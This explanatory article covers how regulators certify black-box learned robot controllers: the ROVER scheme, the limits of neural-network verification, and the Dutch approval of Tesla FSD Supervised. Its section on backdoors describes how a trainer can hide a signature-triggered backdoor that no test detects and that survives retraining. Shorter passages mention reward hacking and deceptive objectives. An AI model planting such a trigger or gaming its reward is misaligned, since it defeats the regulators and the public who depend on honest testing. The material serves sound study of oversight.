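# How regulators certify black-box robot controllers, and what is left to the designer

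## Learned robot controllers and the two roles

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. Engineers used to write this software by hand, but many newer robots use a controller produced by training, usually a neural network. An authority that must decide whether such a robot may work near people often receives the controller as a finished product whose internals it can't inspect. For example, a maker might use trial and error in simulation to train a small wheeled robot to cross a cluttered room to a target, then hand the robot to a safety authority. The authority may put the robot in a room of its choosing, run it a hundred times and record every run, but it may not read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) or find out what behavior the training encouraged.

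A real robot much like this one, the cheap research platform TurtleBot3, was one of two test cases for ROVER, a certification scheme that Sakano, An, Manocha and Xu first described in November 2025 under the name SAFE-SMART. The robot's controller receives 24 distances from a laser scanner covering a half circle, along with the direction and distance of the target. At each step it returns one of five turning rates, while the forward speed stays constant.

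### Policy, closed loop and trace

Roboticists call the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does a *policy*, and write it π. For a learned robot, "policy" and "controller" name the same thing. A policy never acts in a vacuum, so the basic equation couples it to its surroundings:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the robot and the room at step $t$ (the robot's position and heading, and the positions of the obstacles), and $\pi(x_t)$ is the action that the policy returns in that state. The function $f$ stands for everything else (motors, tyres, floor, furniture) and gives the state one step later, $x_{t+1}$. That new state goes back into $\pi$ and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call this a *closed loop*. The TurtleBot's policy receives only a few sensor readings, not the full state, so $\pi$ in this notation includes the sensors.

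*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of closed-loop control with a robot on a grid. In still air, the robot takes the same path to the goal whether it follows a fixed list of moves or a closed-loop policy. If a gust pushes it off course, a robot following the fixed list makes the remaining moves anyway and misses the goal. The policy has an action for every square, so a robot following it still reaches the goal.

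This complicates certification, because a certifier can observe π only when it is coupled to a particular $f$. A robot that steers well on carpet may steer badly on wet tile, even if its weights haven't changed. Small differences can also grow, because each action affects what the robot encounters next.

Most real machines are more complicated than the equation. Gammelli and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone whose object detector runs about 30 times a second, while its map updates twice a second, its route planner runs 10 times and its flight controller 200 times. Each component uses the others' latest output. An outside examiner can ignore most of this, since the whole stack amounts to one π.

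A *trace* is the sequence of states recorded at every step of one run, $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, define a system's behaviour in the same way, as a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and that some series of actions could produce. Other authors write "rollout", "trajectory" or "episode", and often include more than the states. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, a learning robot's traces also include actions and rewards. An outside authority can film where the robot went and may be able to log its commands, but neither record would include the reward, which is a number inside the maker's training code.

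Some policies return the same action every time they meet the same state. A *probabilistic policy* returns a set of probabilities and draws from it. Facing a box, it might give "hard left" 70%, "gentle left" 25% and "straight on" 5%, and then, in effect, roll a die. The notation becomes $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $x$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the probability of a whole run, $\tau$, as a product, here with $x$ for the state:

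$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(x_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$$

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action the policy draws and each response from the surroundings. This product shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. A policy that picks its most likely turn with probability 0.95 at each step will pick it fifty times in a row in only about 8% of runs. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore end in different places, so one clean run is weak evidence of reliability. Runs can vary even when the policy is deterministic, because the surroundings still vary, as when wheels slip or people move chairs.

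### What a reward does

The TurtleBot's policy came from *reinforcement learning*, a systematic version of the trial and error in the opening example. The designer writes a *reward*, a formula that gives a number after each step. Training software lets the robot act, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Nobody shows the robot the correct move, and the feedback it does get has limits. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives a description that also applies to robots: the feedback is indirect and often imperfect, and an action that looks good immediately may have consequences many steps later.

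To take those later steps into account, training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run:

$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and reaching the target earns 100 points. That bonus is worth about 35 points from ten steps away and about 12 from twenty. Discounting is one way training comes to favour short routes without an explicit instruction to do so.

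The first version of the TurtleBot's reward had three terms: points for facing the target, a penalty for getting too close to an obstacle, and a large final reward for success or penalty for failure. None of them penalised jerky steering. A policy with jerky steering might score nearly as high as a smooth one, in which case training would do little to favour the smooth one.

That gap between the designer's intent and the reward formula is a general weakness of rewards. Manganaris and colleagues cite *reward hacking*, in which a policy collects high reward through behaviour the designer never intended. They also argue that rewards are poorly suited to expressing requirements that extend over time. Their example is an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. This requirement takes one line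 of logic to write but is awkward to express as a number per time step.

A designer who dislikes how a learned robot behaves can rarely fix it by correcting a line of code, because no single line produces the behavior. The designer usually changes the reward instead, for instance by adding a small penalty for abrupt turns, and trains the robot further. This produces new weights and therefore, strictly speaking, a new policy, to which the old test results do not automatically apply.

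### Black box and white box

A *white box* is a system whose architecture, weights or equations an examiner can read and analyse. How much that can be worth is clear from a textbook case in Gammelli and colleagues, in which a controller has to bring a sliding mass to rest at a fixed point. The controller multiplies the distance from the point by one number, $k_p$, and the speed by another, $k_d$, and pushes back with the sum. Two quantities, the eigenvalues of the system, govern whether the motion dies out. They are the two solutions λ of a quadratic equation:

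$$\lambda^2 + k_d\,\lambda + k_p = 0$$

If $k_p$ and $k_d$ are both positive, both eigenvalues have negative real parts and the mass settles from any starting position. If $k_d$ is zero instead, the mass oscillates forever. An examiner who can read the two numbers and knows how the mass responds to a push can therefore determine whether it will settle without running a trial.

If the controller is sealed, the examiner can only displace the mass, let go and watch, from as many starting points as time allows. The controller is then a *black box*, a system of which an examiner sees only the inputs and outputs. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version, in which the observer knows neither the controller nor the dynamics and sees the state of the closed loop at finitely many moments. An authority that picks its own test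 room, by contrast, knows a good part of $f$, but not π.

"Black box" describes an examiner's access to a controller, not a property of the machine. The ROVER researchers trained the TurtleBot's network themselves, so it was a white box to them. They treated its internals as hidden for the exercise, not to protect a trade secret. Even someone who has every weight may be unable to explain why the robot turned left, and Manganaris and colleagues count poor interpretability among the well-known faults of neural-network policies.

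### Designer and regulator

The *designer* trains the policy and can change it. It knows the architecture, the training history and the reward. It controls the weights and decides what to alter and when a version is ready to submit. The *regulator* is the outside party that sets the safety requirements and judges whether the policy meets them. It controls the test conditions, meaning the rooms, the obstacles and the number of runs. It cannot change the weights, so if it wants a gentler robot, it has to ask the designer for one.

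Each side doesn't know something that matters to the other. A designer may know that no obstacle ever moved during training. The regulator can learn this from a sealed policy only by rolling something across the robot's path, and it has to think of that test first.

European car law splits the roles in a similar way. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority issues, refuses and withdraws certificates, while the manufacturer is responsible for every aspect of the approval, even if it was not directly involved in all the design and construction. The law defines a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a top speed above 25 km/h, so the TurtleBot would not qualify. A carmaker that bought its driving policy from a supplier would be responsible for software that it might be unable to open or retrain. The two companies would then share the designer's role, and the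 regulator's recommendations would have to go through the carmaker to reach the supplier.

A test laboratory runs the robot, and the regulator decides whether it has been shown to meet the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, separates *testing*, which determines a product's characteristics, from the *decision*, a conclusion that the product has or has not been shown to meet its requirements. A laboratory can carry out all hundred runs and compute every score without making that decision. In the European Union such laboratories are "technical services", which the approval authority designates. For some rules the designated service may be the manufacturer's own in-house one, according to the law's contents list on the legislation tracker EU Monitor. This would be hard to defend if the service also made the decision. American practice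 allows similar delegation. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, encourage agencies to use private testing and certification where it helps, and note that the agency keeps the authority to make regulatory and procurement decisions.

In procurement, a buyer who runs acceptance tests before paying also resembles a regulator. The buyer can set requirements, choose the test conditions and reject the robot, so within its own purchase it does everything a regulator does, but it cannot permit or forbid the robot for anyone else. *Conformity assessment approaches*, a chart from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) showing which party may do what, lists testing as the buyer's only function and reserves certification for independent bodies. However, ANSI also notes that an independent party may in some circumstances base certification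 on a purchaser's tests.

Operators, who run the robot day to day, have the weakest claim to the role. They can collect more traces than any laboratory and can usually switch the robot off. But they want to keep it running, and a regulator may need to restrict their conduct. An operator that also bought the robot can act as a buyer, subject to the same limits as other buyers.

So a laboratory can do the regulator's hands-on work, and a buyer can take on the regulator's whole role within a single contract. The regulator is still not neutral. ISO/IEC lists regulators with purchasers and consumer groups among the bodies that represent the people who will have to live with the product, and it reserves "third party" for those with no such interest.

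### One round of ROVER

ROVER turns this division of powers into a repeatable procedure. The regulator starts with safety rules in ordinary language, for example that a robot that comes within half a metre of an obstacle must move away within 50 steps. Each rule is then translated into a form that a program can check. The policy runs many times, and each run produces a trace. The program compares the traces with the rules and calculates robustness values, the margins by which each trace keeps or breaks a rule. Three metrics summarise these values across the whole batch. The regulator uses them to make a recommendation, for example that avoiding obstacles should matter more than arriving quickly. The designer works out how to change the reward, trains the policy further and submits the new version for another batch of runs against the same rules. The designer keeps the weights throughout,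 and the regulator tests each version as a black box. The scheme sets no number of rounds in advance, and they continue until someone with the authority to do so accepts or abandons the policy.

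## Why judge by behaviour: the argument and its premises

Under ROVER the regulator never opens the controller. Sakano and colleagues defend this mainly on grounds of realism, since regulators often have nothing but observable behaviour to go on. There is also a more ambitious defence, on which behaviour would be the right thing to judge even if the designer handed everything over:

1. The regulator does not get the controller's internals.
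2. If the regulator did get them, they would not settle whether the robot is safe.
3. Safety is a property of the robot acting in its surroundings over time.
4. An outsider can observe and sample that behaviour.

Therefore the regulator's verdict must rest on behaviour.

The conclusion could mean that evidence of behaviour is necessary for a sound verdict, or that it is sufficient. Someone could easily defend the first, weaker claim and then rely on the second.

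### Three senses of "black box"

The term "black box" is part of the trouble. Sakano and colleagues apply it to any system whose inner workings are either unknown or "too complex to reason about", and these two situations have different causes and different solutions.

Sometimes the maker withholds the controller's weights, though a competent outsider might learn something from them. A contract or a law could change that immediately. Sometimes the agency has the weights but lacks the skill, hardware or time to analyse them, a problem that money can solve. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count auditors' limited budgets and expertise among the main constraints on access, along with trade secrets and security. And sometimes nobody, including the designer, can work out from the weights whether the robot will keep clear of people, a problem that only research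 can solve.

A controller can be a black box because its maker keeps it sealed or because nobody can understand its workings. The sliding-mass controller in the previous section is a black box only while its maker keeps it sealed. A large robot model with published weights is a black box of the second kind, because nobody can interpret the weights although anyone can download them. A maker's refusal to disclose a controller supports the first premise. The second premise requires the much stronger claim that nobody could tell how the controller works even if the maker disclosed it.

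### Why makers withhold

Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could use the weights to copy the product and the training recipe to build the next version. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) expect developers to limit outside access unless the law requires otherwise. They cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, in which the company said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also moves from the first premise to the second, because Google had a reason to keep its code secret and asserted that the code was of little use to inspectors.

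Secrecy is also less absolute than the first premise suggests. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on a model through an interface without being able to copy its weights. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person, and financial auditors handle confidential accounts under contracts that penalise leaks. Some laws already give authorities the right to examine more than behaviour. The first premise is still often true, but it is true because of bargaining and law, so it doesn't show how much the internals would be worth as evidence.

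### What a proof from the weights would take

The most valuable thing a regulator could get from a network's weights is a proof that no input in some range produces a forbidden output. Testing cannot provide such a proof because the range contains too many inputs to try.

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each one adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A ReLU is therefore either "on" or "off". Once an analyst fixes which units are on, the whole network collapses into a linear formula, and standard methods handle linear formulas easily. Take a toy network with two ReLUs:

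$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

The two units have four on/off combinations. Both units on would require $x$ to be positive and negative at once, so a checker can discard that case. Both are off only at $x = 0$, where $y$ is 0. In each of the other two cases, the formula reduces to $y = x$. The checker has therefore proved that the output equals the input for every number, without running the network.

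But each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. They tested their program, also called Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of these by letting units temporarily break the on/off rule during the search, repairing them as it goes, and splitting into cases only when repair fails. With it they proved, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier dedicated tools had managed networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

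Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, in under two minutes per question. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Across the main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The runner-up's team built its tool in two months with an AI coding agent, so the shortage of specialist staff may be getting easier to overcome.

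Still, the 94% figure makes the field look more capable than it is. The competing teams vote on which problems enter the main track, and many of the problems are local. A typical one is whether a classifier's label for one photograph stays the same under any change of up to 1/255 in each pixel. A proof for that photograph does not extend to others. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network runs on rounded numbers. The table compares some of the competition's networks with two robot models described in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and return movements.

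| Network | Parameters | Question put to the verifiers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with simplified flight model | 275 | Does the drone settle, from states in a given region? | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the turn advice right over a range of encounters? | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Does the label hold near one image? | 160 of 200 |
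| GR00T N1.7 (vision-language part) | 2 billion | None | None |
| ScaleVLA (vision-language part) | 552 billion | None | None |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The vision-language part of GR00T N1.7 is about 14 times that size, and Yu and colleagues describe models of its kind as relatively small. ScaleVLA is somewhat less difficult than its size suggests, because half of its language network never runs and each piece of input activates only a fraction of the rest. But nobody is close to proving how either model behaves in every kitchen it might enter.

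The second premise holds for these robots, because today's tools could not verify their controllers even if the regulator had the weights. It is much less certain for ROVER's own TurtleBot, whose policy takes 26 numbers and picks one of five turning rates. Current verifiers can probably handle a policy that small, so a regulator with the weights might well be able to prove that the robot never chooses to go straight when an obstacle is directly ahead. Whether a robot is a black box in the strongest sense therefore depends on the size of its policy and the verification tools available at the time.

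### A harmless part in an unsafe loop

Even that proof would cover only a single decision, and the third premise concerns a sequence of them. Suppose a robot steers by turning back towards the target by 80% of the heading error it reads. This rule never turns the wrong way or overcorrects. An initial error of 10 degrees shrinks to 2, 0.4 and then 0.08 degrees over three steps.

Now fit a slow sensor, so that each reading is two steps old:

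$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.8\, e_{t-2}$$

Here $e_t$ is the heading error at step $t$. Starting again from a steady 10 degrees, the robot goes to 2, then −6, −14 and −15.6, because it keeps correcting an error it has already fixed. It then swings to 21.5 degrees and back to −32, and in a corridor it hits the wall. The steering rule hasn't changed, so everything an examiner could prove about it in isolation is still true.

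The ACAS Xu proofs have the same limit. They establish what advice the network gives, but two aircraft can still collide if the advice comes late or an aircraft responds slowly. Sakano and colleagues make the related point that a robot that oscillates or drifts slowly towards danger can look safe at every moment.

When Sakano and colleagues moved their TurtleBot policies from simulation into a real room, with the map scaled down and the speed halved, the robot turned more often. Yu and colleagues' largest model succeeded in more than 96% of attempts on two standard sets of simulated tabletop tasks, but its average success rate fell to 45% when the objects or the scene changed and the model was not retrained.

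The premise is sound, but it is a weaker argument against white-box methods than it may seem. An analyst who knew both the steering rule and the delay could calculate that the swings die out if the correction is below about 62% and grow if it is above. This calculation gives a better answer than any number of test drives, and it requires both the controller's internals and a model of the surroundings. Ladner and colleagues include two benchmarks of this kind, in which the network given to the verifier contains both the controller and the machine's dynamics, but both are tiny. The drone benchmark in the table has 275 parameters, and only two of the thirteen tools could prove anything about it. Its flight model is a small network trained to approximate a drone that moves in two dimensions, so the proof holds for the approximation, not for a real drone.

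The premise also rules out some black-box testing. An examiner could feed recorded laser readings to a policy and note the turns it outputs, without inspecting the policy itself. This test would still miss the delay, because the policy's turns don't affect the next reading.

### Sampling a policy that rolls dice

ROVER's other test case is a kart in the video game *Mario Kart*. The kart's policy is probabilistic, so when Sakano and colleagues ran the trained driver 100 times with the same track, goal and conditions, the traces differed. One of their rules forbids the kart to accelerate in a sharp turn until the turn has nearly levelled out. The driver kept this rule in 87 of the 100 runs. A regulator who watched one run would have had an 87% chance of seeing no violation, and one who watched ten would still have had about a 25% chance.

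Large robot models can be random by design. ScaleVLA begins each batch of movements with random noise and refines it in four steps, so the same camera image can lead to different motions. The regulator therefore needs many runs to estimate how often such a robot breaks a rule. A later section covers the statistics for choosing how many.

An outsider can sample behaviour, as the fourth premise says, but only under the conditions that the test happened to create. Sakano and colleagues say explicitly that ROVER does not try to cover every situation or hunt for rare events. More generally, Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. For a robot, the chief assumption is that the test resembles the place where people will use it. ScaleVLA's fall from 96% to 45% shows how much can depend on that assumption.

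### The case for opening the box

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with more access can find more, and several of their reasons carry over to robots.

The first is the search for failures. A tester who can't see inside the network has to guess which situations are dangerous. A tester with the weights can compute gradients, which indicate how to change each input to push the network towards a bad decision, and follow them to a failure. Casper and colleagues cite work in which attacks on reinforcement-learning agents, a family that includes the TurtleBot, were stronger when the attacker had access to the target's internals. Many black-box attacks estimate the same gradients, but more slowly.

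Access also lets an auditor test components separately. If a robot stops for a pedestrian, the auditor can't tell from a video of the run whether its detector detected a person or its planner was about to stop the robot anyway.

Examining a model's internal activity can also give stronger evidence that a behaviour is absent than testing the model from outside. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Testers without internal access can only collect conversations in which it did not. If an auditor found that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the model could not be treating them differently on that basis. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for this are imperfect.

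They add an easily overlooked category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For robots, this may be the easiest improvement to make. If a regulator reads that no obstacle ever moved during training, they know to test the robot with moving obstacles.

Most of their evidence comes from image and language models, and it shows that access helps auditors find faults, not that an auditor with access can declare a system safe. Cen and Alur take a middle position. They want black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it exposes no trade secrets, works for any architecture, costs little and yields evidence that can clearly be attributed to the system under test. But they concede that it cannot reveal what developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice. To decide how much more an auditor needs, they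 propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. This means settling what the law presumes and how strong the evidence against that presumption must be, then asking whether queries alone could supply that evidence.

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, argues that deployment should not depend on understanding a model's mechanism. It says such understanding is unnecessary where others can check the outputs, and not enough where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. Societies authorise surgeons without a theory of their cognition, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, liability and the power to withdraw that authority. The paper also cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues (2026), which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal activity revealed a hazard and how well its output dealt with it.

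The surgeon comparison is useful but limited, because examiners have long experience of how people fail, whereas a learned policy may fail in ways that no examiner would think to test. The clinical result is discouraging for an engineer who hopes to repair the model from the inside, but it arguably gives a regulator a reason to examine the internals. An inspector only has to notice that something is wrong, and in that study the internals revealed hazards that the output did not address.

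The paper calls behavioural evidence "necessary but not sufficient" and accepts that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. It argues for tying approval to a specific use, with monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a way to revoke it.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, come closer to the bold reading. They argue that regulators should estimate failure rates statistically, because proofs from a network's weights don't scale and require access that regulators lack. Their preferred tool, RoMA, disturbs an input at random many times and estimates how often the network's answer changes for the worse. On the ACAS Xu networks, where exact calculation is possible, its estimates came within 1% of the true values in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that sampling can measure a failure rate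 without a proof.

The argument has two limits. First, Levy and Perl say formal proof can handle at most a few thousand neurons, but entrants in the 2026 competition have exceeded that, at least for local questions. Second, RoMA needs the network's confidence score for each possible answer. A regulator who films a robot sees the turn it made, but not the scores for the other four. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, access to those scores already counts as "grey-box".

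### Backdoors that no test will find

The failures so far have been accidents. A dishonest designer is a harder case, and the best-known result on it counts against both camps. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a trainer who hides a mechanism in a classifier so that anyone with a secret key can change an input very slightly and get whatever output they want. In their example, a bank outsources its loan model, and the trainer can then sell applicants a tiny change to the last digits of the amount they request that guarantees approval.

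One way to plant a backdoor in any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the key's owner can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original model's. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, even by querying them side by side. The proof assumes that forging signatures is computationally hard, as most of cryptography does.

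This is close to the worst case for a regulator who relies on tests, because a million clean runs would not be evidence against such a backdoor. But if testers practically never hit a trigger by chance, as the same proof shows, ordinary operation won't either, so test scores remain an accurate guide to the risk of accidents, though not of sabotage. Levy and Perl likewise exclude malicious attacks from their certificate.

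An inspector who can read a model may still miss a backdoor. The signature construction is secure against detection by queries, but an inspector who could read the network might spot the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors for two simple types of model. In these, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under their cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell the altered model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data.

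Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the worry by showing that if an attacker can only slip falsely labelled examples into the training data, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger rule. The defender can learn the rule with the same training procedure that taught it to the model. This helps an honest designer whose data someone else has poisoned. It offers a regulator little protection against a dishonest designer, who controls the random numbers and the weights and can use them to plant a backdoor instead. The regulator would also need examples of the trigger, which it doesn't have.

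All of this work concerns classifiers and language models. A policy that picks one of five turning rates is a classifier in form, so the signature construction would plausibly work on it too. But the attacker would have to deliver the signature through a physical laser scanner, whose noise would alter the last digits of every distance.

Most of the defences that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss work without detecting the backdoor. A regulator could supply the random numbers for training and require a cryptographic proof that the designer ran the agreed algorithm. This works when the designer only provides computing power, but much less well when the customer is paying for the designer's expertise in designing the training. Adding noise to the inputs while the system runs can disable a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the inputs. Further training does not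 solve the problem, because an attacker can build the signature backdoor to survive it. ROVER's rounds of retraining could therefore improve every score and still leave such a backdoor in place.

### Which conclusion survives

Evidence of behaviour is necessary, as the modest reading claims, and the third premise is almost enough on its own to show this. A robot's safety depends on delays, floors and people that the weights do not describe. Any calculation about the closed loop needs a model of those surroundings, and someone has to run the robot to find out whether the model is right. This is true even if the regulator has full access and perfect verifiers.

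The argument for judging by behaviour alone wrongly assumes that if the internals would not settle the question, they would not help. A gradient search, which uses the internals, might find one fatal arrangement of obstacles. That would not settle how safe the robot is in general, but the regulator would certainly want to know about it.

The regulator would not need the weights to confirm a failure. In the verification competition, when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. A regulator could similarly require the designer to search for failures with full access and hand over the worst cases, then recreate them with the sealed robot. If the designer claimed to have found no failures, the regulator would want an independent team to search through the kind of interface that Casper and colleagues describe,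 because the designer has an incentive not to search hard.

Where a regulator has no such access, it must decide on behaviour alone or not decide at all. The lack of an alternative does not make behavioural evidence sufficient, so the regulator should issue a narrower certificate. It would cover accidental failures in conditions like those of the test, but not failures caused by triggers that someone may have planted.

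## What authorities see in practice

In European car law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 gives approval authorities access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work, and lets them require the manufacturer to explain how it developed a system. This counts against the first premise of the argument for judging by behaviour, that the regulator does not get the controller's internals. If an approval authority never looks at a network's weights, it has either decided it doesn't need them or has no means of using them. A Dutch decision of April 2026 gives some idea of how an authority uses these powers.

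### A policy with a driver attached

On 10 April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised after more than 18 months of examination. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and accelerates in a wide range of conditions. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla describes it as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data", so it is a learned policy, on a much larger scale than the TurtleBot's.

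It is also a driver assistance system and does not make the car self-driving, as RDW stressed when it announced the approval. The driver remains responsible and may let go of the wheel, but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road. Inattentive drivers get warnings, and if they stay inattentive, they temporarily lose the use of the system. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), a letter from the Dutch infrastructure minister to parliament, distinguishes such systems from automated transport, in which the vehicle performs every driving task without a driver's active involvement.

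RDW therefore approved a policy, a monitor and a supervising human together, and a crash record can't show how safe each one is on its own. Suppose a policy makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km and drivers catch 99 in 100. One error per million kilometres then goes uncorrected. A policy that makes errors ten times as often produces the same record if drivers catch 999 in 1,000. If drivers using the first policy become less attentive and catch only 90 in 100, ten times as many errors go uncorrected, although the policy hasn't changed.

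In April, RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, the wording in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* was "at least as safe as". Neither statement includes comparative figures that would let an outsider judge which wording is more accurate.

### An exemption in place of a rule

The approval has two legal bases. UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, Tesla's system does not fully comply with it. RDW therefore also relied on Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. This article lets member states make exceptions for technology that harmonised rules do not yet cover, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. Ford's hands-off motorway system,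 BlueCruise, was approved the same way.

Under Article 39, the manufacturer must show with test results that its technology is at least as safe as the rules it departs from would require. The national authority can then issue a provisional approval for its own territory while the European Commission and the member states consider an EU-wide approval. Other countries may accept the provisional approval in the meantime.

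An inspector can check a car against a rule clause by clause. But to judge equivalence, the authority has to compare the car with something else, and the result depends on what that is.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected within a week. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argued that the system appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC is particularly worried about hands-off driving combined with manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. It also objects to the procedure, in which the committee votes behind closed doors. Article 40 commits the Commission to steps towards adapting the general rules once the EU authorises an exemption, so a vote on one company's product becomes what ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*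 calls a major policy decision.

### Whose kilometres

Press reports give conflicting figures for the testing. RDW itself reports more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km that cars with FSD Supervised had driven in Europe.

Those two figures can't describe the same driving, because covering 1.8 million km in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. At 60 km/h, a single car would cover 180,000 km in that time, a tenth of the total. Unless RDW kept about ten cars on the road throughout, most of the distance must have come from Tesla's test vehicles. RDW confirms that it used Tesla's data, and says it checked how the company collected them and whether they were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

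RDW ran some tests itself and audited the designer's tests. Its public explanation covers test runs, data and statistics, but does not mention examining the network's weights.

RDW published this explanation because of a dispute over other figures. Tesla had opened the approval process in November 2024 with a letter that linked to its own safety report. It has claimed that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation in which researchers criticised the figures. Tesla had compared crashes serious enough to set off an airbag with broader American statistics that include milder ones. It had also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety equipment. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted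 described the figures as misleading marketing rather than a serious study, according to DutchNews' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

Infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans answered questions about this in parliament on 16 June and refused to pause or reopen the approval. The official transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2026), records him saying that RDW had not based its assessment on the disputed figures. When a member asked whether he had personally read the figures and studies, Karremans replied that the ministry held the assessment, that it involved billions of data points, and that he had not gone through them all. The next day, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it.

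The comparison RDW describes is better than the one the researchers criticised. It set European test cars with FSD Supervised against the most recent Teslas without it, so the cars' age and equipment should matter much less. But it is unclear who was driving. If Tesla's trained staff supervised the test cars while ordinary owners drove the others, the staff would account for some of any difference. The roads might also have differed. RDW may have corrected for both, but outsiders can't check because it treats much of the file as commercially sensitive. Tesla asked for that confidentiality in 2024, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

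Popa reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without testing anything themselves, so their authorities saw less than RDW did. The European system is meant to save effort this way, but a mistake in one authority's comparison can then spread to other countries without anyone repeating the test.

RDW continues to collect evidence and now requires monthly rather than yearly reports. By the time of its June explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", or about 600 km per car. RDW does not define a relevant incident in its explanation, and the incident-free distance again reflects the driver's performance as well as the policy's.

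### Sweden's objection and the speed limit

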